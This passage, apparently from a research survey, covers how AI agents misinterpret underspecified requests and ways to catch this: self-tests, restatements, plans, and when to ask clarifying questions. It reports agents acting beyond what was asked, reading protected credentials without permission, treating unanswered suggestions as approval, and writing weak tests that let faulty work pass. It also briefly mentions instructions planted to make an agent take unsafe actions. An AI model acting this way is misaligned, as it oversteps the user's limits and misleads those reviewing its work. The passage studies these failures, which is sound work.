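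Averaged over six agents, 88% of individual tests passed on the correct program, so most of the expected results were right. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 5, caught only 55.5% of the planted faults, even though 96.1% of its tests were valid. GPT-6 Astra caught 50.1%, and the other four caught less than 40%. Programs that the same agents wrote from the specifications passed 82% of the reference tests on average.

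One program's specification said that a search command should accept several files, and the planted fault made the command ignore the second file. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with a single file and missed the fault, while Claude Opus 5 tested it with two and caught it. Claude Opus 5 also wrote some weak tests. One asked for a script for the Elvish command shell but checked only that the output was long and mentioned some commands, so a version with another planted fault passed even though it produced a script for a different shell.

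Uncertainty about the right answer doesn't explain these gaps. Egashira and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a working copy of the correct program, so it could look up the expected output for any case it thought of. The share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the share of faults caught only went from 37.7% to 38.1%, because the agent still didn't think of the cases that would have exposed most of the faults. Sion and April saw the same pattern on a smaller scale, in an agent that had read its specification correctly.

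These results are a reason not to assume that a false pass means the agent misread the task. But two qualifications make them less reassuring about how well agents understand ordinary requests.

First, the specifications were unusually good, because the researchers had revised them repeatedly to remove ambiguity. When they replaced the specifications for 30 of the programs with the developers' own documentation, GPT-5.6 Sol's share of valid tests fell from 86.7% to 75.4%, and failures caused by missing information became three times as common. So tests more often expect the wrong result when requests are of ordinary quality.

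A suite can also be unreliable even when most of its tests are valid. If each test has an independent 96% chance of being right, a suite of 20 will be entirely right only 44% of the time. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) measured whole suites that four models wrote from specifications alone. The suites accepted a correct program written by people in only 30% to 56% of cases, depending on the model. Claude Fable 5's suites did best on this measure, but they rejected only 13% of the wrong programs that the same model had written for the same requests. This would be expected if a model's tests shared its mistakes, but tests with too few cases would also let wrong programs through. The 13% figure also comes from only seven repositories.

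### How to tell them apart in a failed job

A reviewer can borrow the comparison from *TDD-Agent* and run the agent's tests on work that is known to be correct. For the mailing list, the manager could select the right customers by purchase date, which leaves 850 names. The agent's test expects 800 names, so it would fail on this list. The reviewer could then see in the agent's log that it got 800 by applying the login rule, and trace the wrong number to the misreading.

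The agent may still have misread the request even if all its tests pass on the correct list. Suppose its only test customer had neither logged in nor bought anything for two years. A rule based on logins and a rule based on purchases would both remove that customer, so the test can't reveal which one the agent used.

*VerifierBench* (2026) calls a similar habit "confirmatory self-testing". It studied agents that write programs to judge other agents' solutions, and examined 16 such programs that imposed a condition the task didn't justify. For eight of them, the agent had tested its program only with solutions that met the condition. Another program treated a missing optional setting as empty, although the documentation gave it a default value. Every test of a valid solution supplied the setting. A reviewer who saw only the tests would call this a missing case, but the agent had also got the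 rule wrong.

So the reviewer also needs to know what the agent thought should happen in the case that failed. The best evidence is its plan, or the notes it made before writing the code. A later explanation is less reliable, because the finished code is already in the agent's session and may shape its answer. If the plan was to "remove anyone without a login for 90 days", then the agent meant to remove the customer who bought a coat six months ago.

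| The agent's tests on correct work | The agent's plan for the failed case | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| All pass | Right result | A coding slip that no test covered |
| All pass | Wrong result | A misreading that no test exposed |
| At least one fails | Right result | A mistake in the test, plus a coding slip |
| At least one fails | Wrong result | A misreading, probably in both the work and the test |

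A failed test needs a closer look before it counts as evidence that the agent misread the task. The test may require a harmless detail, such as names in alphabetical order, or it may cover a different case from the one that went wrong. If the plan doesn't mention the failed case, the agent may never have thought about it, and a reader can't tell from the table whether the failure came from an oversight or a misreading.

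When the plan contains a misreading, the reviewer can trace the right answer to its source, as the 60-stage review did. If the request or the shop's existing files defined "inactive" as no purchase for 12 months, the agent overlooked or misunderstood information it had. If the definition appears nowhere, the request was underspecified.

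## Restating the request before acting

In a restatement, before acting, the agent says what it thinks the request means. In the mailing-list example, this would let the marketing manager compare the login rule with the intent behind the request while all 1,000 customers are still on the list.

A restatement is useful only if it would be false under another reading of the request. "I will remove inactive customers" is true whether the agent judges inactivity by logins or by purchases, so the manager will agree without learning which rule the agent is using. "I will delete the 200 customers who have not logged in for 90 days" is true only under the login rule, so a manager who meant purchases has a good chance of noticing the misreading.

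### What to put in a restatement

The agent can build a restatement in five steps, shown here with what it might write to the manager:

1. State the result. "The list will shrink from 1,000 customers to 800."
2. Name the choices that the request left open. "You didn't define 'inactive', so I used no login for 90 days."
3. Give a concrete consequence of each choice. "This deletes a customer who bought a coat six months ago."
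4. Say what will stay as it is. "I won't change customer accounts or order records."
5. Wait for an answer if the action is hard to undo. "I can't restore deleted entries, so I won't start until you reply."

The coat buyer matters because "no login for 90 days" sounds like a fair description of an inactive customer, and the manager might accept it without much thought. The agent can find a customer like the coat buyer without suspecting that purchases matter. If it picked three of the 200 at random and showed their recent logins and orders, at least one would have bought something in the past 12 months about 91% of the time. Examples are much less likely to expose the 60 customers the agent wrongly keeps, because three picked from the 800 who stay would include one of them only 21% of the time. The manager would probably have to notice that mistake by reading the rule itself.

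Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether people make better decisions when they see consequences. Their 80 volunteers each approved or refused 12 actions proposed by an agent, half of which broke a restriction that the user had set. In one case, the user had told the agent to send an auditor summary totals only, but the agent asked to send a harmless-looking file that it had built from raw invoice rows. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces:

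| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The bottom two rows isolate the effect of stating the consequence. After adjustment, the effect was a drop of 7.9 points, but it is uncertain, with a 95% credible interval from a drop of 19.7 to a rise of 3.8. The first two interfaces also hid the user's restriction, which real users would know because they set it, so those rows may understate how well short prompts work. The unsafe actions came from malicious instructions planted in the agent's material, not from misreadings. Even with the best interface,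 people approved about a quarter of the unsafe actions.

A restatement can also be clear but not match what the agent then does. In a small study for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the most common agent error was a mismatch between the action the agent described and the one it carried out. *Natural Hoare Logic* (2021) proposes a safeguard for a similar problem in program verification. The system translates the user's sentence into a logical formula, translates the formula back into ordinary language, and asks the user about that translation. The mailing-list agent could likewise write its restatement from the filter in its script and get the figure of 200 from a trial run that deletes nothing.

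Waiting for an answer takes the user's time, so the agent should wait only before actions that need confirmation. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), students who didn't want to be interrupted while an agent searched their files still wanted to confirm an email before the agent sent it. The study recommends a preview and explicit confirmation before any action that is irreversible or visible to other people.

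### Restating the request to itself

An agent can also write out its interpretation of the request without showing it to anyone. Copying out every condition may help the agent notice a detail it skipped, such as a definition of "inactive" in the request. But copying can't supply a definition that the manager never gave. Similarly, Haeri and Ghelichi's model recovered only some of the rules missing from its tickets.

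Reflection can fail even when the agent has already read the relevant fact. *SEAM* (2026) studied agents that operate a computer through its screen. It recreated an agent's exact state just before the agent confirmed an action, then let one copy continue and asked another whether the action should go ahead as it stood. When the relevant fact was in a request email that the agent had read several steps earlier, agents answered "stop" only 2% to 14% of the time, and asking made almost no difference. Several agents decided to go back and reread the email instead of answering. Agents will therefore probably do better to restate the request while rereading the original text than to restate it from memory.

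Some developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) had several agents draft plans and treated disagreement as a sign of a gap or a weak assumption. If one agent defined "inactive" by logins and another by purchases, the developer would learn that the word was ambiguous. If both chose logins, that would be only weak evidence that they had read the request correctly, because models can share the same default reading.

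### Read-back and teach-back

Air traffic control has long relied on a form of restatement called read-back. The controller gives an instruction, the pilot repeats it, and the controller listens for mistakes, so the pilot is in the agent's position and the controller in the user's. Cardosi (1994) analyzed recorded radio traffic from control towers in *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* and found that pilots made mistakes in at most 1% of read-backs, but controllers left about 40% of those mistakes uncorrected. At a 1% error rate, about four in every thousand read-backs would contain an uncorrected mistake. Cardosi (1993) had found similar results for aircraft en route in *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*.

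Controllers train to listen for these mistakes, and they know what instruction they meant to give. Most users of agents have had no such training, so they may well miss more than 40% of them. Controllers also sometimes give the wrong instruction and don't notice their error when the pilot correctly repeats what they said. In 386 reports of communication errors, common contributing factors included high controller workload and pilots hearing the clearance they expected.

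Read-back mainly tests whether the listener received the right words. That is useful over a noisy radio, where both sides already agree on what an altitude or a runway number means. An agent receives the manager's typed words intact but misunderstands them, so it could perfectly read back "I will remove inactive customers" without revealing the mistake. The aviation results are better evidence of how often listeners overlook a mismatch than of the value of repeating a request.

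In medicine, teach-back involves more than repetition. *Teach-back*, a systematic review, defines it as a cycle in which someone explains something, the recipient explains it back or demonstrates it, and the educator clears up any misunderstanding and checks again. *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* cites a recent meta-analysis of studies with adult patients and their care partners, which found no consistent effect on knowledge. It did find that patients became more confident in managing their health and followed health advice better, but the certainty of this evidence was low to very low. These outcomes mostly concern what the patient learns or does, while the important measure for an agent is how many misreadings the user catches.

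Hospital teams also use closed-loop communication, in which the person receiving an order repeats it and the person who gave it confirms. *Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products* found that the trauma teams it observed did this for 111 of 151 medication orders (73.5%) and 13 of 21 blood orders (61.9%). These figures don't show how many errors the method prevented. The study was prompted by an accident in which an incomplete verbal order led to a patient with O-negative blood receiving O-positive. Repeating that order word for word wouldn't have supplied the missing information.

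People can adopt these habits more widely. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix found that pilots in approach control gave full read-backs more than 82% of the time in 2004, up from 60% in a 1996 study. But *Introducing standardized "readbacks" to improve patient safety in surgery* surveyed 92 hospital providers, residents and nurses, and all three groups rated lack of time as a barrier. An agent can write a restatement in seconds every time, but the user still needs time to check it.

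### Showing the user a plan

Many coding agents have a plan mode, in which the agent writes a plan and the user approves it or sends it back before any files change. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes plans with seven sections: the goal, the context, files to modify, new files, implementation steps, verification criteria and risks. None is reserved for choices that the request left open, although the agent could put those under the goal or the risks. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) looked at plan files in open-source projects. The plans mostly covered steps, file locations and tests, and the researchers saw no clarification of requirements. A plan to "load the customer table, select inactive customers, delete them and run the tests" would fit that pattern, and the user could approve every step without finding out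 what the agent meant by "inactive".

Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, had 24 people build or analyse spreadsheets, once with a plan mode and once without. In plan mode, the agent asked clarifying questions and then presented a plan of at most seven one-sentence steps. Only 10 participants changed the first plan. On average, participants stated 4.1 requirements in reply to questions and 0.7 after seeing a plan, though the questions came first, so there may have been few requirements left to state. Requirements did emerge earlier with plan mode, where only 10% of new ones came after the agent had edited the spreadsheet, compared with 35% without it. The finished spreadsheets were similar either way. But the tasks, such as making a household budget, had no single right answer, so the researchers couldn't count how many misreadings people caught.

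*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) provides more direct evidence on flawed plans. In the experiment, 248 people worked with an agent on six everyday tasks. Three of the agent's plans were good and three had flaws. One flawed plan combined two actions in a single step, and the agent then missed a transaction. The researchers scored whether each person's trust matched the quality of the plan. The scores imply that participants who couldn't edit the plans trusted good plans and flawed plans each about 87% of the time. On those figures, a user's trust in a plan is no evidence that the plan is sound. However, all the flawed plans were for high-risk tasks and all the good ones were for low-risk tasks, so differences between the tasks could have affected the comparison.

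Letting people edit the plans didn't solve the problem. It raised the average quality of the worst plan from 2.0 to about 2.4 on a five-point scale, but lowered the three good plans from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. It also increased mental demand and frustration. The participants worked from task descriptions the researchers had given them. The marketing manager would know the intent better than they did, but might also read less carefully.

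### Approving without checking

Users of Anthropic's coding agent seem to pay more attention to plans than to requests for permission to run a single command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), they reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. The 39% doesn't measure how well people check plans, because they may reject a plan for reasons other than a misreading or approve one that misreads the task.

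Anthropic ran a controlled test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the ordinary permission prompts, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these figures to support replacing the prompts with its own automated check, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. Even so, the decline is a reason to reserve restatements for decisions where a misreading would do harm.

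Presenting an agent's work more clearly doesn't reliably help people judge it more accurately. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three 12-person studies of a web-browsing agent. In the first, participants found the agent's record of its work wordy and repetitive, and missed small errors that mattered. For the last, the researchers built an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. They were judging finished answers, so the result applies only indirectly to restatements made before the work. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) also found that refining a plan could raise people's trust without making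 them better at judging it, although explanations did improve their judgments.

Users at least have a chance to check a short restatement. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) could use an agent's displayed reasoning to oversee it only when they could keep up with the reasoning and understand it. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns against approving a plan because it is long or confident, and recommends commenting on specific weaknesses. The manager could also reply with more than "yes". A reply such as "Yes, get rid of anyone who hasn't bought anything in a year" would reveal the mismatch even if the manager had only skimmed the restatement.

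Some users can't check a restatement because they haven't decided what they want. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) gives an invented example in which a manager asks a colleague to "look into" a client's account. The colleague writes a risk analysis, and the manager can say it isn't what was needed but can't say what was. A restatement would have let the manager react before the colleague wrote the analysis, but the manager would still have had no settled intent to compare it with.

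### Departing from what the user approved

Agents sometimes treat a suggestion as agreed when the user never answered it. In one case in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), the user ignored an assistant's suggestion and asked about a basketball game instead. All four of the tested agents later sent a report without confirmation, even though they had the whole conversation available. If the mailing-list agent proposes the login rule and the manager replies only with a question about next week's newsletter, the agent still has no approval to delete anyone.

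Even explicit approval doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow the plan. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four different models. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and test the fix. The agent often skipped, reordered or added phases, and its compliance scores were 13% lower on average on a harder set of tasks. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced these departures and helped the agent fix more bugs.

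Those plans were general workflows, so the scores measure whether an agent did the right kinds of work in the right order. An agent could score perfectly and still go back to using logins after the manager had corrected the rule to purchases. One developer in *The Work Behind Delegation* described agents as "great at executing, but pretty bad at preserving product direction over time". Developers in that study kept the plan in view throughout the work. The agent could similarly keep the agreed definition in its instructions and check the script's filter against it just before deleting anyone from the mailing list.

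Approving a plan can also remove later chances to catch the agent departing from it. According to the handbook, some approval options in Claude Code also let the agent edit files without asking again. If the manager approved removing 150 customers and the script selects 400, the agent should stop and restate the job, even if its permissions let it continue.

The user's intent can also change after approval. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which simulated users sometimes change their minds without fully saying so, in some cases because the agent's question made them reconsider. Better interaction helped the agents, but they still did far worse than agents with full information about what the user wanted. After hearing about the coat buyer, the manager might decide to keep everyone who signed up this month as well, and mention it only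 in passing. The restatement the manager approved would then be out of date, and the agent would need to send a new one before deleting anyone.

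## Deciding when to ask the user, and what

When an agent restates the task, the user has to notice any mistake. A clarifying question asks directly about the choice the agent is unsure of, such as "Should I judge inactivity by logins or by purchases?" But every question takes up the user's time, so the agent needs a way to decide which ones to ask.

### What a question is worth

A question is worth asking when

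p × r × L > c

Here p is the chance that the agent has misread the request, r is the chance that the answer will correct a misreading, L is the loss from doing the wrong work, and c is the loss from asking. L and c need the same unit, such as minutes of the user's time.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the agent has misread "inactive" and a 50% chance that the manager's answer would correct the misreading. Wrong work would waste 60 minutes of the manager's time, and the question would take 5 minutes to answer. Asking would save an expected 0.30 × 0.50 × 60 = 9 minutes, which is more than 5, so the agent should ask. If the chance of a misreading were only 10%, the expected saving would be 3 minutes, and the agent should proceed without asking. The break-even chance of a misreading is just under 17%.

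Asking saves much more time when the agent's action can't be undone. If the shop has no backup of its mailing list, the manager might need 20 hours to track down the wrongly deleted customers and invite them to sign up again. The same question would then save an expected 180 minutes, and it would be worth asking even if the chance of a misreading were only 1%. The agent could also take a few seconds to save a copy of the list first, so that a mistake would again take only about an hour to fix. Saving a copy wouldn't help with a farewell email, because the agent can't unsend it.

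The value of r depends largely on how the question is worded. Asking "Shall I go ahead and remove the inactive customers?" will almost never correct the misreading. Asking "Logins or purchases?" might correct it nine times in ten, which would raise the expected saving to about 16 minutes. The rule leaves out the risk that a careless answer can turn a right reading into a wrong one. If that happened in 5% of the cases the agent had read correctly, the expected loss would be 0.70 × 0.05 × 60 = 2.1 minutes, which would cut the original saving from 9 minutes to 6.9.

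The rule is a simple case of what decision theorists call the value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the general form for agents. Let θ stand for something the user might want, b(θ) for the probability the agent gives it, and U(θ, a) for how well action a would serve a user who wants θ. The value of acting now is

V(b) = maxₐ Σ b(θ) U(θ, a), summed over every θ.

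A question q has possible answers y, and each answer would change the agent's probabilities from b to b_y. The question is worth

VoI(q) = Σ P(y) V(b_y) − V(b), summed over every answer.

The agent asks the question with the largest VoI(q) − c, or acts if none is above zero. In the mailing-list example, the agent assigns 70% probability to the login rule and 30% to the purchase rule, and a wrong list scores −60. Acting on the login rule therefore has an expected score of −18. If the manager's answer identifies the right rule half the time and is too vague to use the other half, the expected score after asking is −9, so the question is worth 9 minutes, as before.

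Because the agent always takes the best action available, a question has no value unless some answer would change what it does. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) includes a version of this result and adds that an answer can also matter because it gives the agent permission. "May I delete these 200 people?" can be worth asking even when the agent is sure of the definition. Even a very informative question can be worthless. If the agent would send either list to the same email service, it gains nothing by asking how the service works. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) therefore compares the value of asking with the value of acting immediately, and tests this method against a variant that looks for the most informative question.

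Dong and colleagues tested their value-of-information rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing animals, diagnosing diseases, recommending flights and shopping from incomplete requests. The alternatives included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But in the guessing tasks the agent started with a complete list of candidates (100 animals or 15 diseases), while an agent working on the mailing list has to think of the candidates itself.

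### When the agent sees only one reading

An agent that sees only the login reading has no reason to ask about it. It might put the chance of a misreading at 2%, which makes the question worth 0.6 minutes. If the real chance is 30%, the question is worth 9 minutes, but the formula can't reveal this, because the misreading has distorted the agent's estimate of that chance.

Past jobs can provide a less biased estimate. *FeatureArc* reports on 8,728 sessions in which programmers at Tencent used coding assistants. The user sent at least one follow-up in 43.5% of them. Language models labeled 30.1% of the first follow-ups as adding a constraint, 19.7% as clarifying a requirement and 17.9% as extending the functionality. If no message carried two labels, the first follow-up added a constraint or clarified a requirement in about 22% of all sessions.

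A 22% chance of a misreading would make the example question worth 6.6 minutes, enough to justify asking. The 22% is only a rough guide, because some users will have thought of the constraint only after seeing the work, and others will have missed the agent's mistake and sent no follow-up. The agent also can't work out what to ask from a general rate. The rate could justify asking "Is there anything else I should know?", but a manager who thinks "inactive" is obvious would probably answer no.

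### Finding a second reading

An agent can look for other readings by attempting the task several times. *ClarifyGPT* (2023) describes a method for code:

1. Generate several programs from the same request.
2. Run them all on the same test inputs.
3. If every program gives the same outputs, treat the request as clear.
4. If the outputs differ, group the programs by their outputs and ask the user about the difference.

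For the mailing list, the agent could write five scripts in separate sessions and do a trial run of each on the 1,000 customers. If four scripts used logins and one used purchases, their results would differ for 170 people. The agent could pick one of those customers and ask, "Should a customer who bought a coat six months ago but hasn't logged in since stay on the list?" The manager can answer this question without knowing anything about the scripts.

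The method works only if at least one attempt uses the other reading. If the model chooses purchases in 1 of every 20 attempts on average, five attempts have only a 23% chance of including that reading, and 20 attempts have a 64% chance. If the model always chooses logins, more attempts won't help. The test inputs must include cases where the two readings give different outputs. Outputs can also differ because one script has a bug, so the agent should find out why they differ before it asks the manager.

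Well-chosen inputs are not needed when a solver, a program that checks whether logical formulas can all be true at once, makes the comparison. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) used a model to translate each of 64 requirements for a hemodialysis machine into formal logic five times, and a solver to compare the versions. The versions disagreed for twelve requirements. Two of the requirements set thresholds for flow rates of "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min", so it was unclear which threshold applied at exactly 200. After a clarification step guided by the solver, the versions of every requirement agreed. This shows that the model interpreted the new wording consistently, but only someone who knows the machine can confirm that the interpretation is right.

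Asking a model whether a request is ambiguous seems much less reliable. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026), models were given clear programming requirements and versions the researchers had made ambiguous, and judged whether each was ambiguous. Only about half of the requirements they flagged were. If the two sets were the same size, a model could do as well by flagging everything. An agent that asked whenever it suspected ambiguity would waste about half its questions. It also might not know what to ask, since the models had trouble locating the ambiguity.

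The data may also reveal alternatives. The shop's customer table probably has columns for last login, last purchase, last email opened and date of joining. An agent could take each vague word in the request and list the columns that might define it. It can do this without suspecting a mistake, and the list turns a general worry about "inactive" into a choice between named options. There is some evidence that agents are more likely to ask once they can see such options.

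### How agents handle underspecified requests

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 69 tasks in DevOps, the work of releasing software and keeping it running. The tasks included deleting old branches of a code repository and rolling back a release. The researchers wrote 32 versions of each request, varying how clearly it stated the action, how clearly it identified the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. The right action was the same in every version of a task. Five combinations of model and harness, the software that runs a model as an agent, each attempted all 2,208 requests without human confirmation, and an automatic check recorded what each agent changed.

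The agents usually went ahead. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where they acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required. The paper's abstract wrongly gives these figures as shares of all runs, which were actually 27.0% to 46.3%.

| | Clearest requests | Vaguest requests |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and correct, when the target varied | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| Safe and correct, when the stated action varied | 50.9% | 29.4% |

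Both rows cover only runs in which the agent acted. Unclear targets did by far the most harm. Agents often picked a plausible object and carried on. When the target was vaguest, the agent changed something it shouldn't have in 75.1% of the runs in which it acted.

Under the decision rule, agents should ask more often when a mistake would do more damage, but their behavior hardly changed. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the possible damage was small and 64.0% when it was large or irreversible. The combination that asked most, Claude Code running Claude Haiku 4.5, asked in 42.0% of the low-damage cases and 47.1% of the high-damage ones.

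Agents asked steadily more often as targets became less clear, but not as the stated action became vaguer. Claude Code's rate of asking peaked at 63.1% on the third of four levels of vagueness and fell to 49.6% on the vaguest. Ji and colleagues suggest that agents ask about targets because they can see the candidates. An agent that finds three old branches can ask which one the user means, whereas a vague instruction gives it nothing specific to ask about. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment didn't test it directly.

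The rates also varied widely between systems. Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3% of runs in one harness and 44.5% in another, while DeepSeek-V4 asked in 1.7%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness but 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a plan or a dry run. Ji and colleagues conjecture that agents may ask more often in a harness with a dedicated tool for asking the user. None of these models was among the strongest available in 2026.

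#### Missing and ambiguous information

The newer models in Huang, Li and colleagues' *AM-BENCH* (2026) had similar trouble. The researchers took 48 tasks and made the goal, the context (information needed to do the job, such as which file to use) or the constraints (rules about what the agent may do) ambiguous or missing. They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in four harnesses, for 20,160 runs. A run succeeded if the agent finished the task and obeyed all the intended constraints, including any missing from the request.

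| What was unclear | Runs in which the agent asked | Success without an answer | Estimated success with an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 76.5% | |
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 5.8% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

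Nobody answered the agents' questions. For the last column, Huang and colleagues took each run in which the agent asked a question and replaced its result with the average for the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. The estimates therefore assume that the user supplies all the missing information and that the agent uses it as well as if the original request had included it.

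The agents asked more than twice as often about a missing goal as about an ambiguous one, as one would expect if they ask mainly about gaps they can see. An agent with no goal has nothing to work toward, but it can settle on one meaning of an ambiguous goal and start work. The goal in "Remove inactive customers" is ambiguous rather than missing, so the agent is less likely to ask about it.

Agents asked the fewest questions when the request left out a constraint. They still completed 77.5% of these tasks, about as many as with full instructions, but none counted as a success because every completed run broke a rule that the request hadn't mentioned. In one task, an agent had to create a storage bucket. It left the account's main credentials alone when it had full instructions, but read them in all three runs when the restriction was omitted. The success rate of zero is partly due to the design,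 because the researchers supplied tools that led to protected information. Still, an agent can ask whether it may open a file of passwords without knowing the exact rule.

These results look worse given Tencent's finding that users' first follow-up most often added a constraint. The two sources define constraints differently and cover different work, but together they suggest that agents seldom ask about constraints that users often need to add.

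### When to ask

A question loses value as the agent does work that depends on the answer. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as an upper limit:

VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t))

VOI(0) is the value of having the answer at the start, and C(t) is the share of the agent's actions up to time t that depended on the missing information. If 30 of its first 40 actions relied on the login rule, at most a quarter of the original value remains. The formula assumes the agent can't undo those actions. In the mailing-list job, the agent can easily change its script before running it, so the answer would lose most of its value when the deletion happens.

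To measure the effect, Gulati and colleagues removed information from 84 task descriptions and supplied it at different points in the job, in a message that the agent hadn't asked for. The clearest results came from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of short tasks that use external tools. The scores give the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded:

| When the missing information arrived | Missing goal | Missing input |
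|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that answers about the goal lose nearly all their value after the first 10% of the job, while answers about inputs (the data sources the agent needs) stay useful until about halfway. The table supports the first claim better than the second. When an answer came 30% of the way through the job instead of 10%, its benefit over no answer fell from 0.38 to 0.10 for goals and from 0.13 to 0.03 for inputs, a drop of about three quarters for both. Some of these averages rest on very few cases, so small differences could easily be due to chance.

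Answers about inputs left the agent worse off than never asking if they arrived after the halfway point, but late answers about constraints still helped in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of code repairs. Success there was 0.56 without the missing constraint, 0.81 when it arrived 10% of the way through the task and 0.68 when it arrived 90% of the way through. A late answer can confuse an agent that has nearly finished, but it can also prevent a violation that the agent hasn't committed yet. The abstract's claim that any answer after the halfway point is worse than never asking therefore doesn't hold for constraints in SWE-Bench Pro.

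When left to decide for themselves, agents asked late or not at all. In 300 sessions of simulated office work, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The two models that asked would usually have missed the period when an answer about the goal helped most.

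A short search before the first question can be worthwhile, since the answer may be in last year's script or a note in the shop's files. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that depend on one person's limited attention. When an agent finds the missing information itself, that person has more time for the other tasks. But an agent can also keep working while it waits for an answer, which is a reason to ask early. The mailing-list agent could look quickly through the files, ask about "inactive", then back up the list and write the parts of the script that don't depend on the definition.

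### Which questions help

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) measured which missing details do the most harm in software repair. They had GPT-5 rewrite real bug reports and feature requests from SWE-bench Verified, leaving out one to three kinds of information. An agent solved 23.7% of 700 such rewrites, compared with 43.8% when it had the full descriptions.

The researchers then trained a statistical model to predict success from the information that remained. They used Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the factors behind it. Information about the error averaged 0.183, details of how to make the fix 0.098, and the expected behavior 0.057. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this order is tentative, and it probably doesn't carry over to other work. An error message can point a programmer to the faulty line, but the marketing manager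 has no error message to share, and the agent needs to know the expected behavior.

#### Questions that users can answer

Vijayvargiya and colleagues also compared questions whose answers appeared in the full description with questions it couldn't answer. They found four differences:

| Good practice | A question the user can answer | One the user probably can't |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for evidence | "Share the stack trace" | "What is the middleware execution order?" |
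| Ask for something specific | "Which Python version?" | "What is the optimal version?" |
| Keep the request small | A 10-line script that shows the problem | A description of the whole system |
| Ask about things the user can do or see | The output of a test command | What would happen after a redesign |

The differences were statistically significant but small. For the mailing list, the agent could ask about something the manager knows, such as "Should someone who hasn't logged in since spring but bought something in summer stay on the list?" Asking "What filter should the query use?" would make the manager do the agent's job.

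Asking more questions didn't reliably help. Success levelled off as the number grew, and the share that users could answer fell. The researchers trained a small model, Clariti, to favor questions that were relevant and answerable, and tested it on 250 incomplete descriptions:

| Who wrote the questions | Average number of questions | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
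| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| Clariti | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but with the full description | 0 | 41.6% |

Clariti did about as well as GPT-5 while asking two fewer questions. It succeeded on three more tasks, but that is too small a lead to call it better. Its questions recovered three-quarters of the drop in success caused by the missing information.

When the researchers left answerability out of the training, success dropped to 24.4%. They conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the agent's context. That may be right, but something else probably contributed to the drop, because the share of answerable questions fell only from 37.3% to 34.1%, and GPT-5 nano had a 29.6% success rate with a share of 33.9%.

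#### Getting to the point

A good question also saves the user from having to answer another. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) made three versions of each of 750 short programming problems: one without the goal, one without some technical conditions, and one with a vague term in place of a precise one. They then measured how well eleven coding agents' questions covered what was missing. GPT-5-Coder identified 66% of the missing conditions in its first reply and had cleared up 95% by the end of the conversation.

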